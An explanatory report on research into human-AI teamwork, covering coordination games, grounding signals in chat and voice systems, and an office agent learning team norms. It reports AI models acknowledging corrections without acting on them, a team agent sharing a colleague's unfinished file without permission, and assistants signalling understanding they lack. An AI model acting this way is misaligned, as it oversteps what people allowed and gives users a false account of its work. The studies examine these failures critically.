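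Whether the team loses overall depends on which of those two effects is larger. When there were at most five targets on the screen, teams with the inconsiderate agent had the highest total score, because the agent's own points more than made up for those its partner lost. With up to 15 targets, teams with a more considerate agent scored slightly higher, but the difference was not reliable. People disliked the inconsiderate agent in both versions, choosing it in only 20% and 23% of comparisons. In the Mario game, the team at first lost more than it gained.

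Human-AI teams can do worse than all-human teams even when the AI is no better a player than the humans. *The best team player* (University of Newcastle, 2023) describes a game similar to Pong in which all-human teams did better, although the researchers had matched the AI's skill to that of the human players. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task Affects Team Performance*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) found that human-AI teams also did worse in a virtual-reality control task, and that the gap was larger on harder tasks. What people believe about a partner can also affect such results.

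### What an agent learns from playing with itself

Nintendo's automated player almost certainly follows hand-written rules. Most research agents instead learn by trial and error, often through self-play, in which an agent trains only with copies of itself. Self-play has produced programs that beat experts at Go and other competitive games, but it has a weakness when players are on the same side.

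Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use two small games to show how an agent that plans for perfect play can gain from an opponent's mistakes but lose from a partner's. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the strongest reply and expects 3 points, but gets 7 if its human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent expects its partner to help it reach the best outcome, worth 8 points, but they both get 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

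Players in a cooperative game can fail to coordinate even when neither makes a mistake. Suppose an AI agent and its partner must each choose the left or right route without talking, and they earn 10 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the agent goes left with probability q and its partner with probability p, their average score is 10 × [qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)]. If the partner is a copy of the agent, p equals q, and the score is highest, at 10, when both always go left or both always go right. Nothing in training favours one habit over the other, so the agent learns one or the other by chance.

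Say the agent learns to always go left. It scores a perfect 10 with its copy, but averages 3 with people who go left 30% of the time. An agent that happened to learn "always right" would average 7 with the same people, but the two agents would look equally good in training. "Always left" is a convention, an arbitrary choice that works only because both players make it.

We can use the same numbers to compare possible remedies. An agent that imitates people by going left 30% of the time averages 5.8, which is better than 3 but worse than the 7 it would average by always going right, the more popular route. If 30% of people always go left and the rest always go right, the agent can do better still by copying its partner's first choice, which earns 10 in every later round.

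Conventions in real games are less obvious. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that had learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play, whereas a person would take either hint to be about colour.

An AI can miss what a partner expects even without self-play. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes a coordination game in which an AI lowered the payout by rarely choosing the most popular or expected answer.

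### Overcooked and Hanabi with human partners

Carroll and colleagues tested the problem in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it for 20 points. In one scene, the human stands near the plates and a finished soup, while the AI faces a pot that still needs an onion. Given the kitchen's layout, the most efficient plan is for the human to fetch the onion and the AI to serve the soup, but most people would reach for a plate. An agent designed for a partner who plays perfectly also heads for the plates, so neither of them adds the onion.

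The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, trained a program to imitate the players, and then trained an agent to cooperate with the imitation. Self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves but far worse with a simulated human. The agent trained with the imitation did much better with that partner. The imitation, used as a teammate, mostly fell between the two, as in the route example. The pattern was weaker with real people. The agent trained with the imitation did better in most kitchens, but the difference was statistically clear in only some of those.

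Siu and colleagues found in 2021 that people playing Hanabi preferred a rule-based partner to a learned one, even though their scores with the two did not reliably differ. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports a larger test, in which 241 people each played four games with one agent and four with another without knowing which agents they were. People can like a learned partner, since some of the best teamwork ratings went to agents trained with off-belief learning, which discourages them from reading secret meanings into a partner's moves. Agents that cooperated well with unfamiliar AI partners did not necessarily get high ratings from people, so testing agents with other AIs may not show whether people will like playing with them.

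### Practising with different partners

Developers usually address private conventions by training an agent with partners who don't share them. In fictitious co-play, they train many self-play agents from different random starting points and keep half-trained copies to stand in for weaker players. The final agent then learns to work with all of these partners. In the route example, some partners would go left and others right, so the agent would have to watch its partner before choosing a side.

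This works only if the practice group includes agents with the habits that people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an *Overcooked* kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. Every agent in the practice group is trying to score points, so they all make onion soup. A human who dislikes onions may pick up tomatoes despite the lower score, and the agent trained with this group then spoils the soup, even though its job was to help this person.

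*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains an agent with practice partners chosen because their conventions clash with one another. In one ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only agent tested that beat the average score of 3.25 that participants reached with an expert human partner (p = .045). Few of these studies make a direct comparison with a good human teammate, but the result comes from one kitchen and the p-value is close to the usual cut-off of .05.

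The latest methods also vary the surroundings. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents with many partners in many computer-generated kitchens. The agents also had to predict the game's next moment, which they could do well only by anticipating their partner's next move. In a simple test much like the route example, two players had to meet at one of two goals and stay there. When both the partner and the goal positions were unfamiliar, agents trained with an earlier method that varied only the surroundings scored about half as much as those trained with the new one.

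Zhang and colleagues then recruited 73 people to play in two *Overcooked* kitchens with six kinds of agent. The new agent had never trained in either kitchen, but it had the highest average score, and participants rated it the most adaptable. They also found it less frustrating and felt it got in their way less. The study compared it only with other trained agents, so the results show that the new training method is better than earlier ones, but not whether the agent is as good a partner as a person.

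*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) gives some reason for caution. Forty people played one-minute games with agents trained alongside a variety of deliberately imperfect partners. The method worked well with human partners, but scores were generally lower than when two AIs played together. The paper attributes the gap to differences in how much *Overcooked* the participants had played. That is plausible, since a beginner would be slow even with a perfect teammate. As with the drone crews, the total score doesn't isolate coordination, so the paper's count of collisions per delivery is also useful.

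### Slowing the AI down

Two players can agree on who does what and still get in each other's way if they work at different speeds. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez tested this in the game *Overcooked* in their 2026 paper, *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*. They used one self-play agent and changed only its speed. In the first study it acted on every frame, and in the second it waited between actions for as long as people typically do. The analysis covered 62 human pairs, 91 people with the fast AI and 85 with the slowed one, and each participant played 20 rounds.

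| Study | Mixed team's score ÷ best same-kind team's score | How the mixed team divided the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI at full speed | 0.13 | People did more of every job |
| AI at human pace | 0.75 | AI leaned towards onions, people towards plating and delivery |

A ratio above 1 would mean that a person and an AI did better together than either two people or two AIs. Neither mixed team reached that level. Much of the rise from 0.13 to 0.75 may come from a weaker comparison team, because slowing the AI also slowed the all-AI team. For example, a mixed team that delivered six soups would have a ratio of 0.13 if the best team, two fast AIs, delivered 46, but 0.75 if the best team delivered only eight.

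The change in roles is better evidence that slowing the AI helped. With the fast AI, people did more of the adding, plating and delivering than their partner did. With the slowed AI, the two specialised, and a measure of how evenly they shared the work rose from 1.27 to 1.39. The fast AI may have done less because it had trained only with partners that acted as often as it did, not with people who stood still for many frames. Slowing it down made it easier for people to follow and also brought it closer to its training conditions. Roessling and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch with training, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two changes mattered more.

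Even at human pace, the mixed teams delivered fewer soups than the human pairs (p = .04). The real gap may be smaller, because the researchers excluded people with missing data or who didn't do all the kitchen jobs. This removed 45% of those recruited for human pairs, compared with 10% and 22% of those who played with the AI. If unengaged players were more likely to drop out of the human group, the pairs that remained were unusually good.

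People also adapt to the AI. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026), which introduces the software behind the timing study, reports that human pairs improved gradually as they worked out a shared strategy. People playing with an AI tended to take over deliveries and leave the onions to their partner, with no visible effect on the team's performance.

### When talking takes time

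If silent coordination is difficult, the partners could talk instead. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, using an agent built on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from that year. People and the agent made burgers together against the clock in a ring-shaped kitchen. To make communication useful, the researchers chose burgers that shared ingredients, so a single action often didn't reveal which order a partner was working on.

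The final analysis included 68 participants in four groups. In one group both the person and the AI agent could send messages, in two only one of them could, and in the last neither could. Each person played three games with a basic agent and three with a version that also had a "theory of mind" module, which regularly wrote down guesses about the person's habits and plans and adjusted to them. The table gives the average of people's best scores.

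| Who could send messages | Basic agent | Agent that inferred the person's plans |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |

The silent teams scored highest and the teams with two-way messages lowest, likely because of the effort of communicating. Players moved their cook with the keyboard but had to click a button with the mouse to send one of 11 ready-made messages while the game kept running. Most people who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game. Those who received messages from the agent mostly said they were hard to follow and watched what it did instead, though some said the messages spared them work that the agent had already taken on. Spoken messages would have taken less of the players' attention, so the difference in scores may be due as much to using the mouse as to communicating.

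The extra module had no significant effect on the score, although it had raised the agent's average from 115.5 to 136 in an earlier test with a rule-based partner. Still, people felt better understood by the agent that had it. They mostly attributed this to its actions, such as not repeating a job they had already started.

The language model was too slow to choose each move in the game, so the researchers gave the agent hand-written rules for routine work and a standard path-finding program for movement. The model ran every 25 time steps, or when the person sent a message, to change priorities or handle situations the rules didn't cover.

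## Do AI systems give and read the small signals of understanding?

Messages seemed to slow the burger-making teams down partly because players had to reach for the mouse to send them. People talking face to face can stay in touch with less effort, because a listener can nod or murmur "mm-hm" while the speaker carries on.

Suppose Ana is telling Ben how to restart a pump. She tells him to close the blue valve, and Ben nods. The nod shows that he is paying attention, that he has followed this step and that she can go on. Next she tells him to open the valve by the door. Ben frowns, because there are two valves there. Ana sees the frown, clears up the misunderstanding within about a second by adding "the lower one", and continues.

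Now suppose Ana sends the same instructions as a recorded message. She explains all six steps without seeing Ben's reactions. Ben wrongly guesses that she meant the upper valve and replies "got it". He believes he understood, but his reply covers all six steps, so Ana can't tell that he misunderstood the second. Neither of them notices the mistake until he opens the wrong valve.

### What distracted listeners do to a speaker

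These signals also affect how well people speak. In *Listeners as Co-Narrators* (2000), Bavelas, Coates and Johnson had students tell a stranger about a close call of their own. The researchers distinguished the listener's generic responses, such as a nod or "mm-hm", which would suit almost any story, from specific ones, such as a wince or a gasp, which fit only that moment in the story.

In the first experiment, with 39 pairs, some listeners had to work out how many days were left until Christmas while the speaker told a story. In the first minute, attentive listeners gave an average of 13.3 generic and 3.8 specific responses, while distracted listeners gave 6.1 and 0.3. Raters who could see only the speaker gave the stories 3.10 out of 5 when the listener was attentive and 2.15 when the listener was distracted. However, these speakers had heard the listener's instructions, so some may have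 stopped trying.

A second experiment, with 24 pairs, dealt with that problem. Speakers knew only that the listener would be listening for something. Half the listeners pressed a hidden button at every word beginning with "t", so they looked attentive and concentrated on the words but couldn't follow the story. Their specific responses fell from 2.21 a minute to 0.08, but they still gave generic responses at about 80% of the normal rate. Stories told to them averaged 2.25 faults in the ending, out of a possible three, compared with 0.40 for the other stories. One skilled storyteller, a logger, described outrunning a falling tree and got a slight nod and a smile at the climax. He then rambled, explained why it had been dangerous and said he didn't know how exciting it was.

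Because the researchers assigned listeners to conditions at random, the distraction very probably caused the poorer stories. They could not show statistically that the missing signals were the reason, since a dull story also gets fewer reactions. *The Distracted Ear*, a study of 30 pairs, found a correlation between more specific feedback and better storytelling, but this also leaves the cause uncertain. Signals also seem to affect what a speaker says next. *Addressee backchannels steer narrative development* (Tolins and Fox Tree, 2014) found that storytellers move on to new events after a generic "uh-huh" but expand on what they have just said after a specific response.

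The listeners who counted words nodded at suitable moments without following the story. A well-timed signal from an AI system likewise doesn't guarantee that the system has understood.

### Counting the signals in written chat

People can't nod in a text chat, but short messages can partly replace nodding. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted three "grounding acts": asking what someone meant, asking a follow-up question, and acknowledging what they said. They took 100 emotional support chats, 100 English lessons and 100 attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave the preceding conversation to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in the human and AI messages.

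The AI messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act. The emotional support chats show the pattern.

| Share of messages | Human supporters | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| Acknowledgement only | 12.9% | 1.1% |
| Clarifying question | 3.1% | 0% |

The second row makes GPT-3.5 look more abrupt than it was. The researchers counted an acknowledgement only when the message did nothing else, and GPT-3.5 tended to write "I can understand why" and go straight on to advice. But when an acknowledgement comes in the same message as three paragraphs of answer, Ana has no chance to correct anything before the model answers.

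The study also measured whether the model used grounding acts at the same points as people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. The model averaged about 11 for follow-ups and acknowledgements and close to 0 for clarifying questions. Two people averaged about 37.5 with each other, so people also often differ about when to use these acts.

Shaikh and colleagues traced part of the problem to preference training, in which developers train a model to give the answers that raters prefer. They trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, with this method and tested ten versions saved during the process. The more preference training the model had, the less its grounding acts matched those of humans. An earlier stage of training, on example conversations, had no such effect.

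The paper's abstract says that preference training reduces grounding acts, but this is only partly true for Mistral. Follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0% of its messages, while acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%, well above the human rate, and came at less suitable moments. The preference data for this experiment were synthetic, but models trained on real people's preferences also produced fewer grounding acts. One likely cause is that raters judge a single reply, and a reply that asks a question hasn't answered anything yet. In the synthetic data, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

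Telling GPT-3.5 to ask and acknowledge more made it do so too much. Follow-up questions rose to 42.3% of its messages, about 1.5 times the human rate, and still often came at different points in the conversation from where people asked them.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs of real chats with OpenAI models, along with conversations in which a hidden person played the assistant. The AI assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their messages and gave more than the user had asked for in 45%. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages to an AI, compared with 3% when a person played the assistant. The conversations differed in other ways too, so the AI may not account for the whole gap. The AI assistants also acknowledged what users said too often, which the researchers describe as giving a false sense of understanding.

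Misunderstandings also tended to follow one another. In one of the two sets of AI chats, the chance that a user's message dealt with a misunderstanding was 12% at the start but 30% if the previous message had. This may be because an early failure causes later ones, but some requests are also hard to explain.

The same researchers built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 real opening requests in which the model should ask a clarifying question, ask a follow-up or simply answer. Seven models from 2025 or earlier averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. The models responded correctly in 96% of cases that needed no question, but in only 2% of those that did. The benchmark is somewhat strict, since it treats "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification, when many people would be happy with a straight answer.

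Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, reached 54% when a second program predicted which requests would lead to trouble and prompted it to ask. That program had an advantage because the researchers had used similar programs to choose the requests. Still, the result suggests that the models could ask reasonable questions and that their main weakness was judging when to ask, much as they failed to detect a teammate's needs in the tests of initiative.

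### A puzzle for two

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, February 2026) tests whether two partners end up understanding each other, which counting their questions doesn't show. It uses a task that partners can finish only if they understand each other. A "Helper" sees a pattern of four pieces. A "Worker" has 24 pieces, many of them similar, and must rebuild the pattern from the Helper's written instructions. Forty people each did a practice puzzle and four more with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Half were Helpers and half were Workers, and in half the pairs the Helper received pictures of the Worker's board.

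Pairs with a shared view more often rebuilt the pattern exactly (p < .001), but neither group became more accurate over the four puzzles, although the same pieces kept coming back. In earlier experiments, human pairs who couldn't see each other's work made up for it by talking and checking more. These pairs did not write more without a shared view, and when GPT-4.1 was the Worker, both partners asked for clarification and corrected each other less often than they did with one. Most of their messages just accepted what the other had written, and a Worker's "done", like Ben's "got it", doesn't show which piece is on the board.

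In one session, a Worker who couldn't show GPT-4.1 the board asked whether a placement was right. The model answered that it couldn't see the board and gave the next instruction, instead of asking the person to describe what they had placed. In another session, the person told the model to rotate a piece and had to repeat the correction in the next puzzle. People also shortened their descriptions to phrases like "the checkerboard", while the model kept repeating the full colour and pattern. When the two did settle on common labels, it was mostly because people adopted the model's ID numbers for the pieces.

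The study tested no human pairs, so its comparison with them relies on earlier experiments, many of them spoken. It also had only ten people for each combination of role and view. It is better evidence of how GPT-4.1 fails than of how far the model falls short of a human partner.

### Acknowledging a correction without acting on it

A signal of understanding is useful only if it depends on whether the teammate has understood. If a teammate says "got it" 95% of the time whether or not it has understood, the phrase carries no information. It can also do harm, because people who believe it stop checking.

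In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this link with two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models from 2025. A user made an ambiguous request and cleared it up in a later message. In coding tasks, the models acknowledged the correction in 93.5% of cases but revised their work in only 86.4%. If both figures cover the same cases, the models acknowledged the correction without revising anything in at least 7.1% of them. In writing tasks, the models acknowledged the correction in 84.0% of cases and revised their work in 94.3%, so a missing acknowledgement didn't necessarily mean the model had ignored the correction.

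Revised work could still keep traces of the first interpretation, as when a memo for engineers reads like a presentation to the board. Lin and colleagues found the most traces in code, where an early assumption can shape everything built on it. In a small test, telling the model to discard its assumptions and start again raised the success rate from 17.5% to 27.5% and removed the measured traces. One of the Gemini models also acted as the judge, so people need to check these numbers.

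### Systems that listen while they speak

Speech makes it possible for an AI system to use real backchannels, but older voice assistants can't do so because they wait until the user seems to have finished before working out a reply and speaking it. A full-duplex system keeps listening while it speaks and can make a sound while the user is still talking. Sweezy (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time* that OpenAI brought full-duplex speech to ChatGPT in July 2026 with GPT-Live.

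Many researchers test such systems with Full-Duplex-Bench, a set of recorded and synthetic clips. According to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), each run covers 353 pauses, 119 ends of turns, 200 interruptions and 55 chances to backchannel. The main measure is how often the system takes the turn. It should when the user has finished, but not when the user has only paused or when an "mm-hm" would be enough. *D2* (2026) reports these results for two systems.

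| Result | Qwen3-Omni-D2 | BayLing-Duplex |
|---|---|---|
| Replies when the user has finished | 99.2% | 85.7% |
| Delay before that reply | 0.52 seconds | 5.57 seconds |
| Replies after being interrupted | 99.5% | 100% |
| Stays silent when the user pauses | 21.3% | 72.2% |

The faster system almost never missed its turn, but it also started talking in nearly four out of five pauses. A system that spoke after every half-second of silence would get much the same scores. The slower one waited through most of the pauses, but it took more than five seconds to reply, a delay few people would put up with. It is hard to tell a pause from the end of a turn in time to reply promptly. People do it partly from the words and intonation before the silence.

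*TurnBench* (2026) compared how well 14 systems detect turn endings and interruptions. The strongest caught 84.5% of turn endings, with a typical delay of 0.37 seconds, and 94.5% of interruptions, with a delay of about a second. Pauses and backchannels can trigger false alarms.

AI systems differ widely in how often they give backchannels. In *Context Spanning* (2026), the rates range from about one every 17 minutes to nine a minute (0.001 to 0.150 a second). The attentive listeners in Bavelas and colleagues' experiments gave 11 to 17 responses a minute, including silent nods, so the most active system isn't far from a human rate. But as the system introduced in *Context Spanning* produced more backchannels, it also took the turn more often when it should have left it to the user. Suitable timing also depends on the language, as *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026) argues in introducing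 a French version of the test.

The benchmark scores backchannels by their frequency and by how closely their timing matches that of human listeners. Neither measure depends on comprehension, so the students who were counting words beginning with "t" might have scored quite well. Most interruption tests have a similar gap. They check whether a system stops talking but, as *EchoChain* (2026) points out, not whether its next words take account of what the person said. A newer test, InteractionBench, includes 52 questions asked during long conversations, so it can at least reveal when a system times its responses well but loses track of what people have told it.

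The systems must also recognise people's backchannels. A later version of Full-Duplex-Bench tests this with 98 clips, according to *DiffuPlex* (2026). *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) explains that the system should treat the sound as feedback and keep talking. That is the right response to an ordinary "mm-hm", but a system would also pass the test if it carried on unchanged after a doubtful one, when a human speaker would slow down or explain more.

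### Do good questions make the signals unnecessary?

One can reasonably argue that AI teammates need few of these signals. Nods help people cope with limited attention and with speech, which leaves no record. A language model receives the whole message at once, and a person can reread its reply. If Ben asks which valve Ana means before he touches anything, Ana doesn't need to see him frown. AI assistants also ask such questions more often than they used to.

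Lin and colleagues' results partly support this view. In a small test, models that answered straight away committed to the wrong interpretation 40% of the time, while models that asked the user first never did. Traces of the wrong interpretation remained unless the model also rebuilt its answer after the user replied.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied how questions affect the person answering them. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. The researchers had prepared the assistant's answers in advance. The answers always respected those preferences, but two out of three broke a stated requirement. One planned for a two-week wait when the lock had to be in place within a week.

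| Result | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they checked less. They were also more likely to accept a faulty answer when the fault was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). The questions correctly signaled that the assistant had taken in one preference, and people seem to have concluded that it had the rest of that topic right too.

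This result isn't a reason for assistants to stop asking questions. The researchers fixed the number of errors, whereas good questions should reduce errors in normal use. People also had some reason to accept answers that fitted their preferences better. The difference in how often they pointed out the fault, 30% with questions and 38% without, could also be chance. But the experiment weakens the argument that questions can replace signals given during the work. A question settles one point before the work starts, while Ben's nods and frowns give Ana evidence about every step.

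### Reading hesitation and silence

Ana could correct Ben because she saw him frown. In a text chat, a model normally receives only the message the person sends, not the long wait before it or the drafts they deleted. A voice system can detect hesitation, but the tests described here check only whether it waits through a pause. A person who stops mid-sentence may be looking for a word, doubting the plan or hoping for help, and a system can get full marks without telling these apart.

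People also give AI systems fewer signals of understanding. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people give AI models infrequent and poor feedback. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie in which people made less effort to repair a misunderstanding when they thought their partner was an AI. An AI teammate therefore can't safely assume that silence means agreement. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, when people said afterwards that they had not noticed a fault, they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged 92% of the time.

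## Can an AI teammate learn a team's unwritten rules?

Teams have many rules that they rarely write down, such as what a colleague's silence means, whom to copy on a message, when a draft is ready to show and which jokes are acceptable. Newcomers have to infer these rules, and most people manage it without training.

### How people learn the rules

Suppose Noor joins an engineering team and copies Elena, the head of department, on her first bug report. Elena doesn't reply. Over the next week, Noor sees that nobody else copies Elena on bug reports, and a colleague remarks that Elena gets a lot of email. Noor asks Jonas, a colleague she trusts, whether she should have left Elena out. He says yes, unless the bug could delay a release. Noor has now learned an unwritten rule and its exception.

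Elena's silence alone could have meant many things. Watching her colleagues showed Noor what they did, but not whether they would mind if she did something else. The remark about email was a small correction, so polite that she could have missed it. Only Jonas could tell her about the exception, which she might otherwise not have seen for months. Noor also had reason to pay attention, because she wanted her colleagues to accept her and had a reputation to lose.

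In a 1984 article on group norms, Daniel Feldman named four ways teams acquire such rules: someone states the rule outright, a memorable event teaches it, the group's first way of doing something sticks, or members bring it with them from earlier groups. For example, a team may guard its drafts closely because a client once saw a half-finished one, and a newcomer sees the caution but not the reason. Feldman also argued that groups mostly enforce the norms that help the group survive, make behaviour predictable, prevent embarrassment or express what the group cares about.

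A team may not be able to explain its own rules. Kenneth Bettenhausen and Keith Murnighan proposed in 1985 that members of a new group start by doing what they did in similar situations before. If their habits match, a norm can form without anyone mentioning it. Otherwise, they discover the difference when someone does something unexpected, and then they have to settle it.

Norms can also outlast everyone who started them. In a 1961 experiment, Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell had groups judge how far a stationary point of light appeared to move in a dark room. Actors in the groups gave exaggerated estimates. The researchers then replaced the members one at a time, and traces of the exaggeration survived for several generations after the last actor left.

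Organisations differ in how much they help newcomers. Van Maanen and Schein (1977), in *Toward a theory of organizational socialization*, described organisations' tactics as pairs of opposites. For example, an organisation may train newcomers together, away from their future colleagues, or leave each one to learn alone on the job. Only some organisations give newcomers a predecessor to learn from. Ashforth and Saks, in *Socialization tactics*, surveyed business school graduates four and ten months into new jobs. Those whose employers used more structured tactics reported less stress and less confusion about their roles, but they also made fewer changes to those roles.

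A newcomer can learn a team's rules without adopting all of them. Epstein (1983), in *Socialization practices and their consequences*, explains Edgar Schein's idea that an organisation has some pivotal norms, which members must accept, and many others that they need not. Schein called someone who accepts only the pivotal norms a creative individualist, as distinct from a rebel, who rejects all the norms, or a conformist, who accepts them all. Newcomers therefore have to learn which norms are pivotal as well as what the norms are.

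### Team Agent joins more than 20 teams

In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied Team Agent, an AI that Google developers had built and added to more than 20 working teams at a large technology company. Over five months, people and the agent exchanged more than 41,000 conversational turns, including over 11,000 responses from the agent.

Team Agent had its own account and could work in a team's chats, documents, code and bug tracker. Each team's copy had a separate memory. The agent could act without being asked, for example by filing a bug, scheduling a meeting or sending someone a private message. The developers gave it this wide range of behaviours partly to see how people would react.

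Researchers who had not worked on the agent then interviewed 17 people from 11 teams. Participants described many times when the agent missed something a colleague would have known.

| What Team Agent did | What a colleague would have known |
|---|---|
| Cited old or speculative notes as if they were settled | A file shows what someone thought when they wrote it, and the team may have moved on |
| Flagged differences between versions of a document as contradictions | Drafts are supposed to change |
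| Tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs | A senior manager doesn't handle routine bugs |
| Posted a link to a colleague's unfinished poster | Being able to open a file doesn't give you permission to share it |
| Objected to the language and mood of a sarcastic joke | People here joke this way and don't mean it literally |
| Offered to arrange a meeting when people were debating | Disagreeing in the chat is part of the work |
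| Added emoji reactions in the middle of conversations | A reaction tells others that someone has seen or dealt with the message |

Some of these mistakes wasted a lot of time. After Team Agent commented on the supposed contradictions, developers arrived in the morning to many notifications and left their own work to check them. Team Agent also turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody opened. Its offers to arrange a meeting were awkward because two colleagues then had to turn down a meeting with each other that neither had wanted.

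People use emoji reactions as backchannels, so a reaction from the agent left them wondering what it meant. One participant said that when Team Agent responded to a request for help in the group chat, colleagues assumed someone was dealing with it and stayed out, but the agent wasn't helping.

Other participants valued the agent highly, and one called it a "lifesaver". It suggested a meeting when an exchange had gone on too long, and it prompted two people who were filling a 1,500-person channel with messages to continue in a side thread. When a technical lead asked about a design document, it found one that had sat unnoticed in the chat for a month, and the lead approved it. It also uncovered a software problem in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried.

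Qadri and colleagues conclude that Team Agent could follow a conversation's structure, such as the number of messages, but often missed what the conversation meant to the people in it. Its meeting suggestions fit this explanation. People welcomed a suggestion when an exchange was dragging on and disliked one when a debate was going well, though both exchanges might contain 40 messages. An agent that suggested a meeting after every 40 messages would also have satisfied some people, without understanding either conversation.

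The agent's design probably caused some of the failures. The developers had told it to be friendly and to coach people on how they communicated, so it was likely to comment on someone's tone whatever the team's habits were.

The interviews are strongest as evidence of which kinds of rules an agent can miss. They can't show how often Team Agent went wrong, because participants described incidents from memory and the researchers deliberately chose people with both positive and negative views. Eight of the 17 participants had used the agent for a month or less. All 17 worked at one company where people are used to trying new AI, which may have made them more patient than most. The study also didn't compare the agent with human newcomers, and people also misread jokes and share things too early.

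### Using what people say in private

People could also talk to Team Agent one to one. To protect their privacy, the developers prevented it from using these conversations in the group chat. Some participants found this made it less useful. One compared it with a program manager, who hears in private what team members don't want to tell the group and takes it into account when running the project.

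Suppose Maya tells her manager in confidence that she may need to take leave in March. When the team plans a March launch, the manager can suggest that a second person learn Maya's part. An agent that can't use the private conversation will plan the launch around Maya, while one that can use it freely may tell everyone about her leave. A rule against repeating private messages wouldn't fully solve this, because the suggestion itself might make people wonder whether Maya is going away, so the manager has to judge how much the group could guess.

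One participant said that even engineers sometimes couldn't tell which information to share widely and which to keep within the team. Another wanted an agent that knew what happened in a channel for team leads but was discreet about it elsewhere. Because people didn't trust Team Agent to do that, they moved sensitive discussions, such as those about hiring, to places it couldn't see. This kept those discussions private, but it also removed examples from which an agent might have learned what the team considers sensitive.

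Users can instead state their privacy rules. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) describes SocialBot, a Microsoft Teams agent that people teach with sentences such as "You must share my likes about AI." This works when people can predict which information will matter. The owner of the unfinished poster might not have thought to make a rule about it, since most colleagues would have known not to share it.

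### Earning autonomy

Several participants thought an AI teammate should start with little freedom and gain more as it proved reliable. One pointed out that a junior employee gets easy tasks first. Another said Team Agent "hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space". One team treated it like a new hire and gave it low-stakes work in the team's own chat, where people could easily correct its mistakes.

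For human newcomers, this path works partly because a person's abilities tend to go together. Someone careful with small tasks will probably be careful with larger ones. AI agents are less consistent. One participant said they could be great at debugging and still get the social norms wrong, a combination that is unusual in people. If a team gave an agent more freedom because it debugged well, the agent might post links to unfinished posters. It would be safer to let the agent earn each kind of freedom separately, so that good debugging led to more debugging work but not to permission to share files.

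Team Agent also got less help than a human newcomer would. One participant said people take time to explain things to a junior colleague but expect an agent to be useful immediately. Another learned early not to trust the agent and began ignoring it, which gave it little to learn from. A third compared it to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. This participant said the agent agreed when someone asked it to respond less, but they had no idea where it had stored the request.

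Noor also worried about her reputation, and a team can use that worry to teach her its rules without spelling them out. Qadri and colleagues note that workplaces rely on people caring about their reputation and feeling social pressure. An agent may apologise when someone criticises it, but the criticism doesn't threaten its career or friendships. It may still learn, since developers can tell it to follow local rules or penalise it for breaking them, but they would have to supply a motive that most human newcomers already have.

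### Missing information, memory or inference?

An agent might tag a vice president in a bug for several reasons. It may never have seen how the team handles bugs, it may have lost an earlier correction from its memory, or it may have all the evidence it needs and still not work out the rule. More access would help with the first problem and a better memory with the second, but neither would fix the third.

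AI teammates probably don't lack general social knowledge. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that models predict common norms better than individual people do. A team's own rules are harder for a model because it can't have learned them in training.

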